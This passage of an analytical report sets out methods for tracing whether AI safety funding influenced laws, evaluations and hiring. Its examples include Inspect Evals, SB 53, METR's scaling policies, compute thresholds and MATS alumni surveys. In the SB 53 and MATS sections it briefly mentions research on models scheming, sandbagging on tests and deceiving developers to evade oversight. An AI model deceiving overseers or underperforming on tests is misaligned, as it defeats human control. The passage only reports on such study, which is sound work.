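Funders also pay for work on a tool governments already own, Inspect. According to its *Fourth progress report*, UK AISI released Inspect as open-source software shortly before the Seoul AI summit of May 2024. By September 2025, the companion library, Inspect Evals, held more than 90 tests that people had written or converted for Inspect.

Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, maintains the library through its AI Safety Engineering Taskforce. Open Philanthropy cited the taskforce in its letter on 2024 as an example of what grantees can contribute, but it is hard to trace whether Open Philanthropy's money paid for the work. It recommended £1,256,600 to Arcadia for an office, London effective altruism groups and AI safety community projects, and the grant notice doesn't mention the taskforce. UK AISI had been paying for the maintenance under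 contract since January 2025. In a funding appeal on Manifund, Arcadia valued the work it had delivered by that autumn at about £110,000, and said it had often paid contractors from its own budget as well. Open Philanthropy's money may have helped cover those payments, or may have helped simply by keeping Arcadia open. A breakdown of the taskforce's costs by funder would show whether the grant paid for any of the work directly.

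There is better evidence that governments use the library. Joe Skinner, a UK AISI researcher, called it "core to the work I do". Michael Schmatz, also at UK AISI, wrote that CAISI had based its version of Cybench on the library's copy. Arcadia asked for these statements to support its appeal, though it says it included every one it received. It also reported that some users trusted the tests so little that they repeated the quality checks themselves.

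CAISI has independently confirmed some use. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that CAISI ran a science test from the British test library, and CAISI has run its own tests with Inspect since 2024. Inspect is therefore in routine use at CAISI, while the public reports support a grade of "tried" for the library. The library also gets "tried" at UK AISI, because the staff statements describe use without giving results from two rounds of testing. Its true grade at UK AISI is probably higher.

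The evidence for labs is weaker. xAI ran Cybench with Inspect for Grok 4, so at least one lab has used the platform, but this doesn't show that xAI used Arcadia's copy of the test. Arcadia's appeal lists UK AISI, CAISI, METR and the research institute RAND as users, but no frontier lab. One of Arcadia's engineers was also contracting for Anthropic, which isn't evidence that Anthropic uses the library.

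Download counts wouldn't help much, and Arcadia's appeal doesn't include any. An organisation that reinstalls the software for every automated check can generate thousands of downloads, while a lab that copies it once to an internal server generates one. Under the library's instructions for AgentDojo, users install it directly from the code repository, which the usual counter of Python downloads doesn't record. Counts are more useful for comparing similar products over the same period. CAISI compared models this way and found that Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 did.

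The record of code changes is more informative, because it shows who wrote each test and who reported each bug. A tracer could count how many of the library's tests appear in government reports, then check which of those Arcadia's staff wrote or substantially repaired. Total changes or lines of code would mostly measure effort. A bug report from a lab employee describing a failed run would be stronger evidence of lab use than thousands of anonymous downloads, although the employee might have been working on a personal project.

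### What a contract shows

A contract is strong evidence of demand, because the agency has spent its own money, which it could usually have spent on something else. The amount matters too. Arcadia asked UK AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, and got funding for 1.2. Arcadia attributed the shortfall to the institute's budget and a new requirement to include sales tax. UK AISI evidently wanted the library maintained, but either didn't want it enough or didn't have enough money to pay for what Arcadia thought it needed.

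Contracts are much weaker evidence of influence. SecureBio, which built the VCT, reports a biology research contract with CAISI and participation in a contract to deliver biology tests for the EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models in the European Union. Mueller and Donoughe present both contracts as steps towards making evaluation a standard part of governance. They may be, but the agencies could also leave the work unused, or use it only to check tests they had already built. "Participation" in the EU contract might mean anything from leading the work to reviewing a few questions. Mueller and Donoughe also report briefing CAISI staff who work on biology standards, which shows that SecureBio had access to those staff but not whether the briefing changed anything.

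All of this comes from the grantee, so the first step is to look for the award notices. The US government and the EU publish many of their contracts, usually with the supplier, the value and a short description. If another organisation signed the EU contract, the notice may not name SecureBio, but SecureBio could supply the subcontract. A tracer should then ask what SecureBio delivered and look for it in a later test report or standard. The original tender is also worth reading. If the agency asked for tests of practical laboratory skill in wording close to that of SecureBio's earlier papers, those papers may have shaped what it wanted to buy, unless SecureBio or someone close to it helped write the tender.

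## Finding funded work in laws, codes and official reports

Laws almost never name the research that influenced them, though a government's report on an AI model usually names the tests it draws on. California's SB 53, the September 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, consists of definitions, duties and penalties. To trace research into a law like this, a funder has to look at related documents, such as earlier drafts, staff analyses and lists of supporters, and then ask the people who wrote the law.

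### What citation databases count

The quickest way to search is with a policy-citation database. The commercial database Overton collects documents from governments, international organisations and think tanks, and extracts their references to research papers and to one another. A match shows that somebody writing about policy cited the paper, but not that an official read it. Because Overton includes think tanks, a grantee that publishes both research papers and policy briefs can create matches by citing itself.

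This kind of search misses statutes because they have no reference lists, but some documents about them do. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, has at least 37 footnotes. One cites *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, by researchers at Apollo Research. Another cites an MIT exercise in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Both are graded "mentioned" on the uptake scale. The AI Safety Fund couldn't claim the Apollo paper as its own success, though, because its grant to Apollo was for a different project.

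A tracer can test a database by searching for a paper cited in a document they have already read. If a search for the Apollo paper doesn't return the July analysis, finding nothing for another paper is very weak evidence that it wasn't cited.

Footnotes in a staff analysis also don't prove that the research influenced the bill, because staff are usually explaining a bill that somebody else drafted and may have found the research afterwards. The July analysis is partly an exception, because in it the committee proposed its own amendments and gave reasons for them.

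### Comparing drafts and asking the drafters

The tracer should collect every dated version of the law and of the documents that might have influenced it, and check the dates against the originals. The entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* in AGORA, a public database of AI laws and company policies, gives October 2024 as the date of enactment, but the first version of the policy took effect on 19 September 2023. A tracer who relied on the entry would date Anthropic's policy a year too late.

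Comparing drafts can also reveal ideas that came close to becoming law. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a requirement for independent audits, starting in 2030, to SB 53. The committee's second analysis, from September, lists the changes legislators had since made to address opponents' concerns. They had dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. A grantee whose research supported audits could accurately say that its idea was in the bill for about two months.

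Shared wording is good evidence only if two people would be unlikely to choose it independently. The phrase "risk assessment" is weak evidence because everybody who writes about AI risk uses it. An exception in SB 53 is more distinctive. The law requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get round their controls, unless this happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Whoever wrote that exception knew that researchers build tests to provoke deception, as Apollo did. This suggests that the field's research influenced the law, but doesn't show that Apollo's did. A lab's lawyers might also have asked for the exception so that the lab wouldn't have to report every test that provoked deception.

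Unusual numbers and copied mistakes are more revealing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access to a model. Searching the consultation replies for that figure might show who proposed it. In the July analysis of SB 53, staff described the law's computation threshold as a number of operations per second, when it is a total number of operations. The same mistake in a grantee's earlier briefing would be much better evidence of copying than a shared correct definition.

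Consultation replies are most useful as evidence when the drafters published both a draft and a final text. Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier AI bill, and SB 53 was meant to carry out their advice. According to the Governor of California (2025), the group published a draft in March 2025 and took account of public comments before finishing *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June. If the final report makes a distinctive point that appears in a grantee's comment but not in the draft or any other comment, the grantee has a good case for having influenced it.

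In California, a bill's sponsors are organisations that formally back it and often help to write it. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. An analysis of SB 1047 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. Sponsors probably influenced the text, but they may have done so by lobbying, without using any research. A grant to the Center for AI Safety is also not a grant to its Action Fund, which is a separate organisation.

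Witness lists are weaker evidence. A transcript published by CalMatters shows State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, introducing two of the bill's sponsors as its witnesses. They were there because they already supported it. As with the House hearing at which SecureBio says speakers cited the VCT, it matters who raised the research and whether they had any connection to it.

The tracer should leave interviews until last and use the documents to decide what to ask. Interviews should open with "Where did this definition come from?" rather than "Did you use our grantee's paper?", because most people will politely say yes to the second question. The tracer should also interview someone who opposed the bill, and ask every interviewee for a dated email or draft that supports their account.

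### How safety frameworks became law

The safety framework is probably the clearest example of an idea that outside researchers promoted and governments later wrote into law. METR, then called ARC Evals and part of the Alignment Research Center, described it in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023) on 26 September 2023. Under such a framework, a developer would state which dangerous abilities it could handle safely, test for them, and be prepared to pause if its protections fell behind.

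Anthropic's own policy took effect a week earlier. With inoculation prompting, a similar order of events ruled out the published paper as the source, but here Anthropic has explained what happened. Anthropic (2023) wrote in the policy that its commitments were "designed in the spirit of" the framework that ARC Evals and Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, were developing. It also thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework "which inspired our approach".

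Few grantees will ever have better evidence than Anthropic's credit to METR, because it comes from the user, dates from the time of the decision, and describes what the grantee contributed. The grade is "in routine use" because Anthropic wrote the idea into a standing policy and applied stronger protections under it in May 2025. Anthropic also credited emerging government proposals in the UK, EU and US, so even in this case METR was not the only source.

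METR wrote that it had been consulting "several parties", and in a footnote pointed to statements by Anthropic, California senator Wiener and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. Anthropic and Wiener have both confirmed their part. Wiener's September 2023 press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, announced SB 294, a bill that would require labs "to practice responsible scaling". Companies would have to disclose what they were testing for, how they would respond to warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to make a model more capable. According to the release, ARC was consulted on the bill.

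This is the most direct link between METR's idea and California law, and it doesn't depend on any lab. But SB 294 only stated what the legislature intended to do, and couldn't pass in that form. Wiener followed it with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and then with SB 53. ARC's advice in 2023 doesn't show that METR helped draft SB 53, which passed two years later.

No similar confirmation from Britain was found. The UK government was promoting "responsible capability scaling" that autumn, as Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* acknowledges. Anthropic's chief executive presented the company's policy to governments at the UK's AI summit in November (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*). Other governments could therefore have learned of the idea from METR, Anthropic or British officials.

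By the Seoul summit in May 2024, the labs' own policies had become an important alternative source for drafters. Sixteen companies promised at the summit to publish safety frameworks, and three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed ones, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, points out that the Seoul commitments contain the core elements of those policies: assessing risks, setting thresholds and applying protections. The commitments therefore resemble METR's proposal, but the drafters could have taken all these elements from the labs. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to METR's updated *Common Elements* (2025).

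The EU code has a similar mixture of sources. Its second draft required signatories to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework", which Pistillo also thinks contains the core of the companies' policies. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Open Philanthropy has funded, was a vice-chair of one of the working groups that drafted the code. That would be a good reason to interview him, but it doesn't show which provisions, if any, came from GovAI's research.

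The table compares METR's proposal with Anthropic's first policy and SB 53.

| METR's component | Anthropic's first policy | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Safety levels based on what a model can do | The developer describes thresholds that it sets itself |
| Protections | Security and deployment measures for each level | The developer describes its protections and cybersecurity |
| Evaluation | Regular tests for warning signs | The developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments |
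| Response | A commitment to pause if protections fall behind | The developer describes how it reviews protections before release, with no general duty to pause |
| Accountability | A formal process for changing the safety levels | The developer publishes its framework and explains major changes within 30 days |

The law includes most of METR's structure but leaves out its most demanding part, the requirement to be ready to pause. It does make a company's promises enforceable. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide that METR published for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). A company that promised to pause could therefore be fined for breaking that promise, which also gives it a reason to promise less.

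The official record attributes SB 53 to other sources. In July 2025 the committee added a requirement that developers state their capability thresholds, and attributed it to the governor's expert group. In *What They Are Saying*, a press release on the bill's passage, Wiener wrote that the bill "codifies" the voluntary commitments of companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. By September, according to the committee's analysis, legislators had renamed companies' "safety and security protocols" as "frontier AI frameworks", which is closer to the labs' own language.

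New York's RAISE Act adds little evidence independent of California's SB 53, so funders who count the two laws as separate successes would mostly be counting the same one twice. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes how the amendment, signed in March 2026, aligned it with SB 53.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, offers a rival explanation for why frameworks became law. The most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that reflected what companies were already doing passed. Legislators may therefore have required frameworks mainly because the large labs already had them. METR would still deserve some credit in that case, because it helped Anthropic write the first framework. It had also hoped that voluntary policies would become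 a "testbed" for later regulation.

METR's funders could reasonably claim that METR helped create Anthropic's policy, that ARC advised on California's first frontier AI bill, and that later laws required similar documents. Saying "We funded the research behind SB 53" would be an overstatement. Each funder would also need a grant record showing that its money supported this work, because METR's proposal doesn't name a funder. The proposal credits Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, with help on the wording, so at least one funder may have contributed to the text as well as funding the work.

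### Who chose the computation thresholds

Many AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. A threshold like this is easier to trace than a general idea because it is an exact number. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, suggested 10^26 operations as an example threshold in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

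| Date | Document | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation* | 10^26, as an example |
| September 2023 | SB 294 | Computation, with no figure in the announcement |
| October 2023 | US executive order on AI | 10^26 for most models |
| December 2023 | Political agreement on the EU AI Act | 10^25 |
| 2024 | SB 1047, vetoed | 10^26, and a training cost above $100 million |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | 10^26, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue |

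The paper came out nearly four months before the executive order and gave the same figure, so the claim that it was the source passes the hoop test. But 10^26 is a round number and an obvious choice for anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones. Suppose a funder initially thought there was a 10% chance that the order's drafters took the figure from the paper. If the drafters had a one-in-three chance of choosing 10^26 without the paper, the match raises that probability only to 25%.

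A second lead comes from Politico, where Brendan Bordelon reported in December 2023 that staff at the research institute RAND had helped draft the order. RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, confirmed that its staff had taken part. The threshold determines which companies the order's reporting requirements apply to, so RAND's staff are the obvious people to ask about it. Bordelon's report doesn't show who proposed the number, or whether they had read Anderljung's paper.

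No public record was found of who chose the EU's 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI, another Open Philanthropy grantee, had published estimates since 2022 of how much computation well-known models used. Such estimates made a threshold practical because they let officials work out roughly which models it would cover. Epoch's work plausibly contributed, but without a statement from a drafter the entry should be "no evidence found". The best-known defence of such thresholds, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, can't have been the source, because it came out in 2024, after both the executive order and the political agreement on the EU law.

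The source of California's figure is much easier to show. The executive order covered models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and SB 53 uses the same unusual phrase. Wiener told KQED (*California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*) that SB 1047 drew heavily on the order, and according to the July analysis, SB 53's threshold matches one of SB 1047's. Wiener's office probably didn't get the idea of a computation threshold from the order, though, because SB 294 had already proposed one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a tracer who looked only at rules still in force would miss the document that connects the others.

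Research critical of these thresholds also had some influence, at least for a while. Bommasani and colleagues argued that no single threshold is adequate and that officials should be able to change both the numbers and what they measure. The July version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer. By September, legislators had replaced this power with an annual report in which the state's technology department can only recommend changes.

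### The International AI Safety Report

Grantees often point to citations in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that governments requested after the UK's 2023 summit. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies advised on the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). But its authors had full control over the content, make no specific policy recommendations, and warn that the report doesn't necessarily represent any government's views. A citation shows that the authors thought the research was relevant, but it doesn't show that a government changed a policy because of it.

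Some citations don't show outside attention. Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research and Anson Ho of Epoch AI belonged to the writing group, and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio was an informal reviewer, so a citation of research from any of these three organisations may have come from a colleague. Sources that look independent can also share writers. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the California report's first two authors, were also in the writing group.

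Funders can next look for governments using the report. California's July analysis openly quotes the 2025 edition's warning that acting on limited evidence might prove unnecessary, while waiting could leave society unprepared. This is good evidence that legislative staff used the report, but the warning is the report's own general argument, so a grantee whose experiment it cites elsewhere shouldn't claim credit for the warning.

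Elsewhere, the staff cite particular pages, such as pages 100 to 107 for models evading human oversight. A grantee can check whether those pages rely on its work. Even if they do, that links the work only to the background section of an analysis, and the tracer would still have to connect that section to a change in the bill.

### When critics follow the same money

Journalists also trace grants to governments. In October 2023, Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. A funder might have presented the same facts as a success. Critics in the article argued that this network was drawing lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also worried that licensing and similar rules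 would protect the leading labs, some of which had ties to the funder. For example, Open Philanthropy lists a 2017 grant to OpenAI among its AI governance grants.

Open Philanthropy replied that it had not taken an active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows, and that Horizon was a separate organisation. Horizon denied having a policy agenda. When Bordelon later reported on the executive order, RAND defended its role as the normal work of an institute that provides research to policymakers.

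These replies answer only part of the criticism. A funder can influence policy without choosing each fellow, by deciding which kinds of expertise to pay for. But the fellows' jobs show only that they had access. A critic who says they changed a law needs the same evidence as a funder would: a particular provision, a date and a rival explanation. The RAND case is stronger because RAND confirmed that its staff had helped with the drafting.

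Whether influence is undue is a separate question that depends on whether the funding was public, whether people with other views had similar access, and whether the funder stood to gain. The Nunn-Lugar law, Open Philanthropy's example of a policy that greatly reduced a risk from technology, raises this question. The president of the Carnegie foundation, which had helped pay for the research, arranged the briefing for the two senators. Open Philanthropy offered this as inspiration, but an opponent of the law could have described it as a foundation buying access.

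A funder should expect critics to read any trace it publishes. It can't credibly tell donors that its grantees shaped an order while telling journalists that they only gave technical advice. It can make the trace more useful to everyone by listing the grants, the staff contacts and the meetings it arranged, including those that had no effect.

The critics' method also applies to industry money. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy didn't disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. Two of the five also worked on the California report, Fei-Fei Li as a leader of the expert group and Percy Liang as an author. Liang is also the Stanford scientist whose benchmark research Open Philanthropy funded. He could therefore appear on both a philanthropist's list of grantees and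 a critic's list of people with industry ties, and neither list would show whose interests, if any, affected the report.

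## Counting grantees hired by labs and governments

RAND staff helped to draft the 2023 executive order on AI, and a search for citations of RAND's papers would have missed their role. Funders count hires partly to catch this kind of influence. A trained researcher also brings an employer knowledge that papers usually leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to tell a surprising result from a bug. Ryan Kidd, who runs the research fellowship MATS, argues that training a researcher often takes an apprenticeship, partly because some of this knowledge is hard to write down. Many funders probably also count hires because it is easy, which is a worse reason.

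A funder that reports a hire may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A lab or government hired the grantee | A staff page, a public career profile or the employer's confirmation | What the person does there |
| The grantee works on safety there | A named team, a job description or recent safety research | Whether anyone outside the team acts on the work |
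| The grantee changed what the employer does | A dated change in practice that a colleague attributes to the person | Whether the employer would have made the change anyway |

For example, MATS lists Joseph Bloom, a former fellow, as head of model transparency at UK AISI. His team there has published research on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. This is good evidence for the first two claims. For the third, a tracer would need something like a UK AISI testing procedure that changed after Bloom arrived and a colleague's statement that he was the reason. The uptake scale suits methods better than people, so it makes sense to record hires separately and use "changed a decision" only when there is such evidence for the third claim.

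### What MATS claims about its alumni

MATS pairs researchers, many of them early-career, with experienced mentors for 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. About three-quarters then continue for another 6 to 12 months. MATS began as a student side project, and Coefficient Giving made its first grant of $250,000 in 2019. By 2026 MATS had trained more than 527 people, so it is the field's largest test of whether funding training puts people where they can influence AI companies and governments.

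In a 2025 recruitment post, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and other organizations. A funder can't report this as 200 lab hires, because only three of the named employers are frontier labs and one is a government testing body. Redwood, like MATS, is a Coefficient Giving grantee, so when a MATS fellow goes to work there, one grantee has trained a researcher for another, and no lab or government has yet used the funded work.

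The 80% figure has also changed meaning as people repeated it.

| Who made the claim | Whom it covers | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2025 recruitment post | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Work on AI safety or security |
| MATS, advertising its summer 2026 programme | All alumni, from a total of 446 fellows | Work directly in AI safety or security |
| Kidd, January 2026 interview | All 446 fellows | Hold permanent jobs in AI safety |
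| Coefficient Giving, March 2026 | "Over 80%" of alumni | Work full-time in AI safety and security |
| MATS, 2026 home page | All alumni, from a total of more than 527 | Work in AI alignment, transparency and security |

Kidd qualified the claim about permanent jobs almost immediately in the interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, by explaining that some of these people are independent researchers living on grants. The distinction matters a lot to a funder interested in uptake. When MATS surveyed its first four programmes in 2024, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research. This included 49% who were working or interning somewhere and 29% who were working independently and had not been hired by a lab or government. The mix may have changed since, and MATS could show whether it has by publishing the two shares separately.

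None of this suggests dishonesty. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a critique of the field's evidence, reports that placement rates can differ between a programme's recruitment pages and its lists of accomplishments, and puts this down to organisations updating their figures. But the people repeating the number aren't neutral. Coefficient Giving funds MATS, and its chief executive disclosed in the March letter that his wife works there. The podcast's host has donated to MATS, which also sponsors the show.

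### The 2025 alumni survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. A tracer should find out who analysed the results before using them, but here that is hard to tell. The write-up, MATS (2026), is a set of 31 analyses of how the programme selects fellows, dated 10 May 2026. It has no named author and is not on MATS's own website. The analyses use anonymised applications and mentors' evaluations, so they almost certainly come from MATS or somebody working for it. A note that one data problem was "saved to project memory" suggests that an AI tool wrote at least some of the text. The numbers could still be right, but it would be unwise to quote a summary without checking it against the table underneath.

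According to the survey's summary, 50% to more than 80% of respondents work at an AI safety organisation, depending on the cohort. But in the table, which covers 106 of the respondents, the lowest figure for any cohort is 83%. Adding up the cohorts gives about 101 people at AI safety organisations (95%) and 86 at frontier labs (81%), so at least 81 people must be in both categories. Someone on Anthropic's safety team could reasonably belong in both, but MATS doesn't explain how it distinguished the two categories.

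The frontier lab figures look especially doubtful. The survey lists all 18 respondents from the newest cohort as working at one, although they had only just finished the programme. Most fellows in the extension MATS ran in spring 2024 planned to join a frontier lab, but MATS's review found "no clear successes" among them. The survey lists all four respondents from what is probably the same group as lab employees. Labs might have hired them in the following year, but a mistake in coding the answers seems at least as likely. I would leave this column out of any trace until MATS defines the category.

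Each cohort also has only 4 to 20 respondents, so one person can change its result by up to 25 percentage points.

A different mismatch affects what the survey can tell a funder about how MATS helps. Respondents could name several ways in which it had contributed to their careers:

| Contribution | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
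| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

Alumni named skills more often than any other single category. Yet according to the summary, they named skills less often than connections and credentials, and MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* repeats this as a headline finding. The summary is defensible only if résumés, connections and references are combined into one category, which has 75 mentions. The ranking matters because if MATS mainly teaches people to do research, labs are getting researchers who might not otherwise exist, whereas if it mainly helps capable people get noticed, labs might have found many of them some other way.

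### How much the missing answers could matter

According to the write-up, the alumni who chose to answer were probably more engaged and successful than those who didn't, so the results should be treated as an upper bound on MATS's impact. A funder can calculate how much the missing answers could change the results.

Suppose that 90% of the 123 respondents, or 111 people, work in AI safety, and that MATS had 446 alumni. The survey leaves out 323 people. The true share is 25% (111 of 446) if none of them works in safety, and 97% (434 of 446) if all of them do. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey alone can't rule either out. The 2024 survey had fewer respondents but is more informative, because 46% of the alumni it covered replied. The same calculation gives a range of 36% to 90%.

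Public career records help because they don't depend on anyone answering. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and judged that about 80% were working in AI safety. If that share also holds for the MATS profiles, the range for the share of all 446 MATS alumni working in AI safety narrows to 39–90%.

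Clay's 80% is a rough figure because he had no formal definition of AI safety work and classified people quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement. Some profiles belonged to people still in a fellowship. People who have left the field also have less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn, so public records, like the survey, may be biased toward people who stayed.

The two methods work better together. If a tracer found career records for 240 of the 323 alumni who didn't answer, and 80% of those 240 worked in safety, the range would shrink to between 68% and 87%. It takes less work to choose 50 of the 323 at random and pursue each one by email, through former mentors or by phone until the tracer has an answer. If 30 of the 50 worked in safety, the best estimate for all alumni would be 68%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 78%. This is about as precise as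 the larger search and also covers people who have no public profile, but it only works if the tracer finds nearly all 50.

### Whether the person would have been hired anyway

Even a perfect count wouldn't show how many of these people owe their jobs to MATS, since some might have found similar jobs without it. It also wouldn't show whether the labs benefited. If a lab would have hired somebody equally good instead, it is no better off, even if the fellow would have left the field without MATS.

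On the second question, Kidd reports that hiring managers have money and vacancies but struggle to find people who meet their standards. If so, some of the jobs would have stayed empty for a while, which makes the hires more valuable. On the first, he told The Cognitive Revolution that there are always AI safety jobs for the best people, and that MATS's main task with exceptional fellows is "just to get out of their way". MATS probably makes the most difference to people just below labs' standards, who are also less likely to feature in its publicity.

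Alumni mostly think MATS helped them. In the 2024 survey, only 8% of those who discussed their job applications said it had contributed nothing to their progress. But MATS can help someone who would have got the job anyway. Kidd says that MATS emphasises speeding people up over converting them to the field, and that without such programmes junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answered their emails. Some would presumably succeed. If MATS gets somebody into a job at Anthropic a year earlier, a funder should count one year of that person's work there, not the whole career.

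Mentoring also makes it harder to tell which hires MATS caused. Two of the alumni at Anthropic on MATS's home page, Nina Panickssery and Johannes Treutlein, had worked under Evan Hubinger during the fellowship. Hubinger now leads a team at Anthropic, and another alumnus in the 2024 survey was about to join that team. Working together for months probably does lead to jobs, but it also means that labs are partly using MATS to recruit. Anthropic, which has its own fellowship, might have met some of these people without MATS. Of the 218 MATS fellows in Clay's data, 45 had done at least one other fellowship, so several funders could count the same hire.

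MATS can be evaluated by comparing the applicants it accepted with those it nearly accepted. For summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. Suppose that in two years 80% of the first group work in safety, compared with 60% of the second. That 20-point gap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 34 points, would be decent evidence that MATS makes a difference. If 70% of the waitlisted group worked in safety, the gap would be too small to distinguish from chance with groups of this size, and MATS would need to combine several cohorts.

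The waiting list isn't a perfect control group, since mentors ranked those applicants lower, and MATS or a rival programme may later have accepted some of them. But selection seems to be noisy enough to make the comparison useful. In three earlier cohorts, information from applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in how mentors later rated the fellows. (MATS could calculate this only for people it had admitted, which probably makes applications look less informative than they are.)

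Admitting applicants at random would make the comparison fairer still. Kidd has discussed doing this for a whole cohort of more than 100 fellows, and noted that the risk would fall on "broader civilization" more than on the participants, because a weaker cohort would do less to make AI safe. Randomising only among borderline applicants would weaken the cohort much less. But after its summer 2023 programme, MATS thought it plausible that between one and five fellows accounted for most of a cohort's impact. Those fellows are unlikely to be borderline applicants, and comparing averages would reveal little about them, so anyone tracing their impact needs individual case studies.

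Nobody seems to have run any of these studies yet. Clay publicly asked for help estimating how many people would have entered the field without a fellowship, and *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found no one who had taken up the request.

### When a hire is also a loss

Funders who count lab hires count every move to a lab as a success, even when the job is not in safety. In its report on the 2024 survey, MATS disclosed that three people had described themselves as working on AI capabilities. One former fellow gave their job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", another as "Pretraining team at Anthropic", and the third person was at a start-up incubator. Two of the three had answered too late for the published statistics, which put the share working on capabilities at 1.4%. Including them would raise it to about 4%. Clay similarly estimates that about 30 people from all nine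 fellowships, or 4.5%, work at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

These numbers are small, and a job in pretraining isn't necessarily bad for safety. Someone on the team who cares about the issue may be able to get dangerous biology filtered out of the training data. But pretraining teams exist mainly to make models more capable. Unless this employee affected a decision about safety, the funder may only have helped Anthropic build stronger models slightly sooner.

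Safety teams can have the same effect. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". His interviewer's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed it partly for safety, and it helped make chatbots commercially successful. Kidd doubts that holding it back would have achieved much, because someone else would soon have thought of it.

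The best argument for moving to a lab is access to the newest models, which outsiders can't study in the same depth. Kidd thinks that people trying to understand models' internal workings can do excellent work on freely available models, but that research on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one benefits much more from access to frontier models. Safety staff may also help a lab use outside research. According to Kidd, a former MATS employee now manages Anthropic's external partnerships on AI safety. This person could easily have more influence over which outside research Anthropic notices than most fellows do, but a count of fellows would leave them out.

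Hiring by labs takes researchers away from universities and non-profits. The alumnus who was about to join Hubinger's team planned to pause a PhD, for reasons that ranged from informing Anthropic's safety policies to building up savings. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* describes a sharp rise since 2022 in AI researchers leaving universities for industry. Non-profits also have trouble competing with labs. Kidd put starting pay for a junior engineer at a frontier lab at around $350,000 and guessed that mid-level safety staff earn more than $1 million, compared with $100,000 to $170,000 for a research scientist at FAR.AI. METR pays much more than FAR.AI, but can't offer shares in a fast-growing company. Coefficient Giving complains that it loses potential grantmakers to labs for the same reason.

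Independent groups also do things that lab employees can't easily do, such as testing several companies' models and publishing criticism of them. If a lab hires METR's best evaluator, the lab's own tests may improve while outsiders become less able to check them. Whether that is a net gain depends on how likely the lab is to act on its own bad results. I think most moves from ordinary software jobs to lab safety teams are probably good, but moves from small independent groups to those teams are much more doubtful. So a funder needs to know where each person came from as well as where they went.

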